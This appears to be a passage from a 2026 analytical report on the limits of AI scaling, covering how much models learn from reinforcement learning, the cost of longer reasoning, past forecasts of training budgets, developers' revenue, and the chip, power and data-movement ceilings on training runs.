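| Reinforcement learning, 1 million tokens per attempt | at most 0.000001 | 3 million times less |

If each attempt took 10,000 tokens, R1's 2 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would have produced 200 million right-or-wrong grades. Each grade provides at most one bit, so together they would have provided at most 25 megabytes of information. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 contained more than 5 million megabytes, assuming 3 bits per token.

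Ord acknowledges that these are upper bounds on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth far more than others. For example, learning whether a proof worked matters more than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Developers can also award partial credit, which gives more than one bit per attempt. A constant disadvantage would not reduce the returns to scale. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute to learn the same thing, its curve would sit further to the right but rise just as steeply. The curve becomes less steep only if the information per token keeps falling, as it does when developers move on to longer tasks.

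Ord predicts from this scarcity that progress will be narrower, with models improving at what developers train them to do and showing fewer unexpected gains elsewhere. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues give this some support. They trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming but did not improve it on all tasks. These were short runs on models with 12 and 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about training on thousands of varied tasks.

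### The price of the next gain

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord infers from the slopes of OpenAI's graphs that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain. Using 100 times the inference compute therefore gives the same gain as using 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. To compare this with pre-training, he uses earlier estimates that 100 times the training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, gives the same gain as about 1,000 times the inference compute. Since that is three tenfold increases in inference, reinforcement learning would need six, or about a million times as much compute, to match the gain from one GPT generation.

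Developers could afford the early increases because they started from almost nothing. The table sets pre-training at 1 and follows the total.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold, while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another increase of that size would multiply the total cost by a million. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, after which gains from reinforcement learning would no longer be cheap.

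Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's slopes come from a few points on graphs without numbers, and that better methods can change them. It cites Khatri's results, in which the best recipe rises more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If o1's line was the middle of an S-curve running from 0 to 100%, its rise from 20% to 80% with 10,000 times the compute implies a B of about 0.3 in the formula. With a B of 2, the same rise would take only four times the compute. This is a good reason not to treat the factor of 10,000 as a constant. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's training became more efficient, because Khatri's test problems closely resembled the training problems and AIME's may not have.

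This objection does not affect the cost argument, which depends only on the size of the reinforcement learning stage. Once that stage is as large as pre-training, every further increase is expensive, regardless of the slope. Ord also suggested that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, because he thought pre-training had stalled. The fall in OpenAI's base-model losses in 2026 is strong evidence against this suggestion.

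### Catching up with pre-training

Epoch's 2025 forecast used growth rates to estimate when reinforcement learning compute would catch up with the total compute of the largest training runs. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1 and released it four months later. At that pace, reinforcement learning compute would grow a thousandfold in a year, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold. The largest runs of the time used around 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times the 6 × 10²³ FLOP used for R1's reinforcement learning. Tenfold growth every three to five months would cover that factor in seven to eleven months. Epoch expected the two to meet by 2026, after which reinforcement learning could grow no faster than total training compute, and progress in reasoning might slow.

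At least one developer was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training by the predicted date. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart with this split for Grok 4. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. That account is second-hand, and the model is specialized. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the split for their 2026 models. Ord thought in October 2025 that these companies were close to parity but had not reached it.

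The predicted slowdown in progress was not visible by spring 2026. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that more reinforcement learning compute was still producing major gains. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, listed in April on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Denain and Barry found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Later in the year, better base models also contributed, so faster overall progress no longer shows that reinforcement learning was keeping its pace. Epoch's forecast about compute has largely come true, but its more tentative forecast about progress has not.

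Reinforcement learning could run out of good problems before it runs out of compute. A useful problem needs a reliable check and the right difficulty, because the model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. Epoch AI raised this concern in 2025. Its article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI pushed post-training on a smaller model as far as it could, and that going further would have taken more experiments than it had time for or training data it did not have. Unlike human text, developers can manufacture problems and their checkers, so the shortage is mostly a matter of expense.

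### New abilities or old ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, predicted a limit of another sort. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it within k tries is

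1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training on problems like A raises its success rate on A to 90% and lowers its success rate on B to zero. The table gives the average over the two problems.

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |

Yue's team found that in mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The team read the base model's reasoning on 25 problems it had rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that current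 reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use the reasoning it already has, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

Most users still benefit from the improvement. A person who asks a question once benefits from the rise from 6% to 45%, and a hundred attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right one. But if Yue and colleagues are right, a developer cannot keep improving the same base model indefinitely with reinforcement learning.

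Later experiments gave mixed results. Cheng and colleagues found the same narrowing in mathematics at 1,024 attempts. But on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. They also classified the strategies in 3,840 of the trained model's answers. The trained model used 2.7 strategies per problem, compared with the base model's 3.2, yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same problem. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time, so the base model may also be capable of these strategies.

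Cai and colleagues tried to move the boundary deliberately. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model almost never solved, showed it a stronger model's reasoning on 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points, while the version with help raised it by 9.8. The help is a small amount of distillation, so the developer of the strongest model would need another source, such as solutions written by human experts.

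Epoch disputed the general claim in its 2026 reply to Ord, arguing that scaling reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that no amount of inference compute made possible before, including many of METR's long software tasks. Tasks with hundreds of dependent steps are a hard case for Yue's account. A base model that makes a mistake on 5% of steps would complete 200 of them without error about once in 28,000 tries, so reinforcement learning that only made good steps more reliable would look like a new ability. The limit Yue and colleagues found still holds for ordinary reinforcement learning on short mathematics problems in small models. Nobody has published the same comparison for a leading 2026 model and its base.

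### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

OpenAI's graph for o1 shows scores rising steadily with inference compute, and Ord finds that scores on reasoning tests commonly climb from 20% to 80% with 100 times the compute. For some combinations of model and test, scores level off earlier or rise more slowly.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 in the multiplication test described in the previous section. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders its answer, it has a 20% chance of correcting a wrong one and a 5% chance of spoiling a right one. With repeated checking, its accuracy moves towards 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, whether it starts above or below that level. Five rounds would raise accuracy from 30% to 68% on hard problems but lower it from 95% to 84% on easy ones.

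The remedy in this example is to stop earlier on easy problems, or to use a calculator or another outside check that rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one. Developers have reason to shorten reasoning anyway, since unnecessary tokens cost money. According to Epoch, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The decline in accuracy with longer reasoning is therefore a limit for particular models and tasks, but a weak reason to expect reasoning models in general to stop improving.

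### What each answer costs

In 2026, Ord and Epoch disagreed mostly about who pays for the extra thinking. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but inference adds a new cost with every question. Ord argues that if most of the gain from reasoning comes from writing 30 times as many tokens, each further step in ability will need another large increase in the cost of using the model.

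Epoch replied that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. To get about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed around 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch's rough estimate of the general trend is five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, a 30-fold premium for reasoning disappears in one and a half to two years. The savings come from smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, shorter reasoning, better software and cheaper chips.

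Epoch cautions that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on published tests than in ordinary use, and that there may be a size below which a model cannot be generally capable. Either problem could slow the fall in price.

Most of the disagreement arises because the figures describe different buyers. Someone who needs last year's ability pays less each year, as Epoch says. Ord's figures come from leading models at release, so they describe someone who always wants the newest ability. That buyer keeps paying the high initial price, because by the time it falls, a better model is available. Cost therefore remains an economic limit for them, and whether it matters depends on what the answer is worth. It may be worth spending thousands of dollars on computing for a proof or a repaired program, but not for a dinner recipe.

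### Are better base models still needed?

In the clearest public comparison, Khatri and colleagues used the same recipe on their 8-billion-parameter model and on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Scout had a much higher performance ceiling and passed the smaller model's final performance with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the smaller model had used. The two base models also differed in design and training data, so size may not explain the whole difference. Still, changing the base model had a larger effect than most of the team's adjustments to the reinforcement learning.

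*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) supports this in theory, using a simplified model in which the share of unsolved problems falls as a power of the number of attempts. More training data increases the exponent, up to a limit set by how many very hard problems there are. A hundred attempts leave 32% of the original failures if the exponent is 0.25 and 10% if it is 0.5. Levi recommends training until the exponent is close to its limit before using compute for more attempts. The calculation assumes a perfect check on every answer and a far simpler learner than a language model.

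OpenAI says it decided to train reasoning further because GPT-4's base model could already use written-out reasoning productively. In this account, pre-training creates abilities and reinforcement learning draws them out, which is close to what Yue and colleagues concluded from much smaller models. OpenAI had an interest in this account because it was arguing for base-model loss as the central measure of progress. Mowshowitz objects that a measure covering only pre-training misses at least half the picture, and OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 supports his objection.

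Bob McGrew's prediction that developers would return to pre-training fits what happened next. By 2026, reinforcement learning had become expensive and OpenAI's base models were improving again. Reinforcement learning had kept models improving through the pause in pre-training for about a year and a half, but it did not replace pre-training. A larger base model does not make reasoning cheaper, because the developer pays for the additional parameters at every token, both in practice attempts during training and in the answers it sells.

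## The cost of training: forecasts that money would run out

Larger base models need larger budgets, and since 2018 forecasters have tried to calculate when developers would run out of money. They started from OpenAI's May 2018 post "AI and Compute", which compared the training compute of well-known AI systems and found a 300,000-fold increase from the 2012 image classifier AlexNet to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. The compute of the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than tenfold a year.

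Better chips explained part of this growth, but most of it came from developers paying to use more chips at once. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually, though perhaps not for several years. At the time, the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

### Three forecasts

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, calculated how long the trend could last. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. He assumed that the price of computation would fall tenfold every four to twelve years, so the largest run would become ten times more expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time left is then

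years left = (years per tenfold rise in cost) × log₁₀(spending ceiling / present cost)

He set the ceiling for private companies at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. He put the US government's limit at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project took.

| Who pays | Ceiling | Years left | Trend ends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private company | $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 | 2022 or early 2023 |
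| The US government | $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 | 2023 or 2024 |
| The US government, with special chips 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8.2 to 10.2 | 2026 to 2028 |

Carey presented these dates as upper bounds. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had recently told a US House committee that he expected the growth to continue for five years on existing technology. By this calculation, no private company could afford it for that long. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* also drew a pessimistic conclusion, that if compute had been growing faster than people thought, then each advance in AI had also taken more compute than they thought.

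In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues used 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks to estimate how much computing power each reduction in error had taken. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, compute had grown as roughly the 14th power of performance. The best error rate at the time was 11.5%. Reducing it to 5% would mean performing 2.3 times better, which would take a little over 100,000 (2.3¹⁴) times as much compute. A training run that cost about $1 million would then cost about $100 billion. Under a second curve, which fitted the data about equally well, the cost would be 10¹⁹ dollars.

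Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that developers would soon have to find much more efficient methods or see progress stagnate, but gave no year. Developers quickly found at least some such methods. The best image classifier in Thompson and colleagues' data had trained on about 1,000 Google TPU chips for six days. By early 2022, the best classifier trained on 512 TPUs for two days, about a sixth of the chip time, though its chips may have been newer.

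That later figure comes from Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They extended OpenAI's trend and estimated its cost from the price of renting TPUs, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. On that trend, a run would use just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021 and cost more than $450 million. After that, the cost would pass that of some well-known public projects.

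| Cost of one training run | Date on the trend |
|---|---|
| $3.5 billion, the National Ignition Facility | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion, the search for the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| $450 billion, a peak year of the Apollo program as a share of today's GDP | October 2024 |
| The whole of US GDP | June 2026 |

Even if a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it had not already. They thought growth would "probably slow rather than end abruptly".

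### How fast compute grew

The rapid growth in training compute had ended before these forecasts were written. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice AlphaGo Zero's 1,860. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* reported that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years.

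Growth then resumed at a lower rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown five times a year since 2020 (90% range four to six times), which means doubling every 5.2 months. Doubling every 3.4 months would mean growth of about 12 times a year.

| Growth in training compute | Increase |
|---|---|
| Eight years of doubling every 3.4 months | 320,000,000× |
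| Eight years of fivefold growth | 390,000× |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) to Grok 4 (2025) | 3,000× |

The last row is much lower because of the lull before 2021. It uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of. If OpenAI's trend had continued for eight years after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have taken about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 100,000 times as much as Grok 4.

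Carey, like Lohn and Musser, was right that the early rate of growth could not last, but it ended when spending was still far below the ceilings they had considered. Lohn and Musser thought that GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million to train. According to the forum post, staying on the trend in 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. Several companies could have afforded that, but none had yet seen enough evidence that a language model would earn the money back.

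The compute of leading language models has increased roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, so it was wrong to conclude that growth would stop when the early rate ended. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which describes a later report, nearly made this mistake when it suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, instead expected growth to continue. It thought that private companies alone could fund an increase to about a million times GPT-4's compute, counting better algorithms as extra compute.

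### Cheaper chips, longer runs and larger budgets

Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year while training compute has grown fivefold, which implies that a dollar buys about 43% more training compute each year. This is close to Epoch's separate estimate that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023.

| | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
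| Training compute | 5× | 15,600× |
| Spending on training | 3.5× | 1,840× |
| Compute per dollar | 1.43× | 8.5× |

Most of the growth therefore came from larger budgets, and a small part from cheaper computation. Prices fell unevenly. When Lohn and Musser wrote, the price of computation had not fallen since 2017, although newer chips trained models two to three times faster by using less precise numbers. Epoch AI finds little improvement in performance per dollar from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly a doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

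Developers also trained for longer, which gets more compute out of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs cannot keep getting longer for much more time, because past about nine months a developer would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. The largest runs should reach that length around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

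### What better algorithms add

A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same result with less computation, though it does not lower the price of computation. If developers could rely on such savings, budget limits would matter less, but estimates of the savings differ greatly.

| What is compared | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Training compute needed to match AlexNet, 2012 to 2018 | 1.7× |
| Compute for a given accuracy on ImageNet | 2.2× |
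| Training compute of Llama 3 8B and the weaker Falcon 180B | about 5× |
| Price of running a model at a fixed level of performance | 9× to 900× |

The first rate is calculated from the 25-fold saving over six years that Lohn and Musser report, and the second from the tenfold saving over three years that Thompson and colleagues estimated. The third is Hooker's comparison from an earlier section. The last is Epoch AI's range, which depends on the level of performance chosen.

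People disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Training a small model to imitate a large one lowers the price of running a model, but it does not make the next large model cheaper to train. Llama 3's advantage over Falcon came partly from better training text, and people disagree about whether that should count as a better algorithm.

How much a single discovery saves also depends on the size of the model. Chinchilla's recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter saved nothing for a model with 15 billion parameters, because the then usual 300 billion training tokens already matched that ratio. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, Gopher's developers could have reached the same loss with half of the compute they used, and Megatron-Turing NLG's developers with a third. Researchers who test an improvement only on small models can therefore miss most of its value at large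 scale.

Thompson and colleagues caution that the savings may apply more to matching old results than to improving on the best ones, and that finding better algorithms may itself take more compute. Lohn and Musser make a similar point about the years from 2012 to 2018, when algorithms became 25 times more efficient but developers increased compute 300,000-fold.

Efficiency may have become more important by 2026. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. More hardware may explain only part of the fall in OpenAI's losses, which is compatible with this view.

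### The billion-dollar run

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the cost of individual training runs. Their main estimate includes only electricity and the value the hardware loses during training. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year, because newer chips do more for the same money, so a three-month run uses up about 8% of its chips' value. By this measure, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

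Costs measured this way had grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Extending that rate from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives a cost of about $1.1 billion by January 2027, and the team projected a billion-dollar run by then. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had claimed that a developer would spend nearly that much on one run as early as 2024.

The estimates available in late 2026 fall on both sides of the projection.

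| Basis of the estimate | Cost of one run |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's cost, growing 3.5 times a year to January 2027 | $4.7 billion |
| GPT-6 Astra at 40 times GPT-4's compute, with no fall in prices | $1.6 billion |
| The same, with 49% more compute per dollar each year for three years | $0.5 billion |

The factor of 40 is the rough estimate from the section on OpenAI's losses. Some spending figures also fit a cost of around a billion dollars. Epoch AI, citing press reports, says that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training all its models in 2025. Epoch AI also found that final training runs accounted for less than half of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The projection by Cottier and colleagues looks about right, though the evidence consists of outside estimates and press reports.

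The rise is even clearer in the cost of buying the hardware. One data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is over 40 times what GPT-4's hardware cost, although the $35 billion may also include buildings and power equipment.

### How far present revenue would stretch

OpenAI's revenue passed $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to World Journal's *OpenAI單季營收首破100億美元 虧損率有收斂跡象*, citing Bloomberg. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion by the end of September. Its operating loss grew to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion the previous quarter, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, citing The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, down from $2.50. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about $17 billion,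 but the two companies count revenue differently.

The OpenAI figures come from unnamed people who knew what the company had told its investors, and OpenAI declined to comment. The only figures for Anthropic's 2025 spending also come from press reports, which relied partly on the company's own projections. By 23 November the Hindustan Times was describing Anthropic as publicly traded, and listed companies have to publish audited accounts, so its later finances should be easier to check.

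The table below shows how many more tenfold increases in compute such revenue could support, starting from a final run costing $1 billion. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years, during which costs rise about sixfold. The last column assumes that a developer spends as much on experiments as on the final run, which is probably an underestimate.

| Tenfold steps from now | Final run | Final run and experiments |
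|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| 2 | $36 billion | $72 billion |
| 3 | $216 billion | $432 billion |

OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion could cover one step if investors kept funding much of the rest of the business. The second step would cost more than OpenAI's entire revenue, and more than Anthropic's, which is about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. To afford two steps in about three years, these companies need their revenue to keep growing almost as fast as the cost of training. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the past year, slightly less than the 3.5-fold growth in training costs.

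No training run has yet reached Carey's ceiling of $20 billion for a private company. If the cost of the largest run grew 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion, it would reach that ceiling in the first half of 2029.

Spending across the whole industry may become a limit sooner. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, about twice what a peak year of Apollo would cost today. This covers all AI computing, including the chips used to answer users' questions. The leading developers have grown faster than this total by taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the world's AI computing power, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds more, and Epoch thinks speeding this up would require "dramatic economic changes". The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take two and a half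 years. Epoch's Josh You told the publication Transformer that even a fivefold yearly increase in a company's computing capacity was ambitious, though perhaps feasible.

### If investors stopped paying

Investment could fall well before developers reach any of these ceilings. If half of a year's $1 trillion in capital spending goes on chips, those chips would lose about $140 billion of their value in the first year at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues assumed. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of about $118 billion. This comparison leaves out what other companies earn from AI, but much of the spending still depends on revenue that does not exist yet.

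A developer also has little time to earn back the cost of a leading model. CNAS notes that better algorithms and hardware quickly make it cheaper for others to train a model of the same quality. OpenAI regained its growth in 2026 partly by cutting prices sharply. If competition keeps prices low, a model can succeed technically and still lose money, and investors may decline to pay for the next one. The $11 billion that OpenAI raised in November would cover about one quarter's operating losses at the latest rate.

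There was little sign of such a retreat in November 2026. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and its losses were shrinking relative to its revenue. Anthropic's growth had slowed from over 140% in one quarter to about 47% in the next, which is still more than fourfold a year. OpenAI later added the years 1959 to 2012 to its 2018 analysis and noted that booms and busts in AI seemed to have had little effect on the compute used for training. That is less reassuring now, because the growth in compute before 2012 came mainly from better chips, while since 2020 it has come mainly from companies spending more.

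If spending on the largest runs stopped growing, training compute would still increase as chips improved. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, compute would take almost six years to grow tenfold, instead of 1.4.

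## Chips, electricity and moving data between chips

A developer that can afford a larger training run still needs enough chips, the electricity to power them and links fast enough for them to work together. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a run each of these, and the supply of data, would allow by 2030. The largest runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they kept growing fourfold a year, they would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030.

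### Epoch's ceilings for 2030

For each constraint, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030 and how much of it one developer could devote to a single training run of two to nine months. They gave every uncertain input a low, a middle and a high value, then simulated many combinations to get a range. They measured chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip in 2024.

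| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several US regions | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips (latency) | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

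The calculation for electricity starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, needs 1,700 watts, so all 16,000 need 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

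US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW. Epoch expected 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. If one company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of that into training, it could use 8 GW at once, slightly more than it needed.

A run of this size would also take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed a single developer could get at most about a fifth of the world's supply, so factories would have to provide about 100 million. The bottlenecks in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two. Memory makers had sold nearly all their output of high-bandwidth memory until 2026. Epoch's middle estimate was still that there would be enough chips for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

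Epoch concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips, but thought power might be easier to expand because many companies can build power stations and very few can make advanced chips.

### Sites and chips by late 2026

The evidence since then mostly supports Epoch's supply estimates, but Epoch's assumption about how much of that supply one developer can get looks too high for most companies.

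| Input | Epoch's 2024 assumption | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest campus | 1 to 5 GW by 2030 | about 1.2 GW in November 2026 |
| US capacity for AI | about 8 GW by mid-2026 | 10 GW or more |
| Yearly growth in computing power of new chips | 1.9 to 2.9 times | 2.5 times |
| Share of AI computing held by one company | about a third for the largest | 20–30% for three companies together |

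Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first, with about 1,037 MW for computing hardware. Cooling and other losses bring the total to roughly 1.2 GW. Colossus 2 is second at 946 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene is third at 824 MW. The order is uncertain, because about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

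The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace it would reach about 3.6 GW by spring 2028, but the largest site now under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have only 2.3 GW by then. The record for computing power has risen faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. It doubles every seven months, according to Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026), compared with the nine months that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for leading supercomputers. Epoch AI projects that the largest site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, below the 5 million or so that the trend would give. Builders can turn empty land into a working site in under two years, so larger projects may still appear.

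The estimate of 10 GW or more for the US comes from two rough figures. Epoch AI says AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, and assumes in another study that the US has about half of the world's capacity. Growth of 47% a year, the rate in the 2024 analysis, would have given only about 8 GW by mid-2026.

Chip production has also kept up. The 2024 analysis assumed that production would grow by 30–100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, which gives the range in the table. The 2.5-fold yearly growth given in the previous section is well within that range. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPU chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That matches the highest forecast for Nvidia's H100 shipments in all of 2024. If Broadcom's shipments grew at the same rate as the market, they alone would add another 100 million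 H100-equivalents by mid-2029. Finished AI chips contain their memory, so these shipments are indirect evidence that memory and packaging have expanded as well.

The weakest assumption in Epoch's 2024 analysis is that one company could have a third of the world's AI computing, a share based on Google, which had the largest stock of chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% in 2025, or an average of at most 10% each. A company with 10% of 30 GW that used 80% of it for training would have 2.4 GW instead of 8 GW. By Epoch's conversion, that would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the headline figure. The three companies' shares may grow, however, because they are expanding faster than the industry.

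AI companies also need chips to answer customers' questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The shortage of finished, powered computing capacity therefore still counts as a limit. Epoch's ceilings for 2030 are untested because no known training run has come near them.

### Waiting for the grid

Developers can afford the electricity. The 2024 analysis estimated that by 2030 the power for a training run would cost about 40% as much as its chips, even if developers had to pay for new power stations. The US added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, so it has expanded its power supply on the necessary scale before.

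Time is the greater difficulty. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and new power stations had recently waited an average of five years for permission to connect to the grid. A large transformer could take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid part of the wait by building next to an existing power station, though this can lead to disputes. When Amazon sought 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to limit it to the 300 MW it was already buying, arguing that Amazon would avoid the shared costs of the grid.

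The gigawatt sites of 2026 show that at least some developers found power without waiting that long. But they are a favourable sample, because a list of sites that are running or under construction leaves out projects that never got a connection. In its 2025 update, Epoch AI still judged growth to 2030 feasible but still named chips and energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Why more chips eventually do less work each

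Chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly. In 2024, two researchers, one of them from Epoch AI, calculated how far this exchange would let training grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide the work:

- Each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch, the set of tokens the model reads between two updates of its parameters.
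- Several chips share the calculations within one layer of the network.
- Different chips hold different layers, and pass results along like stations on an assembly line.
- In a sparse model, different chips hold different "experts", sections of a layer that each process only some of the tokens.

All four split the work into smaller pieces, and small pieces are inefficient. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two square tables with n rows takes n³ multiplications but requires moving only about 3n² numbers, so halving n halves the multiplications per number moved. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory. At 8-bit precision, where each number takes one byte, the chip stays busy only if n is at least about 900.

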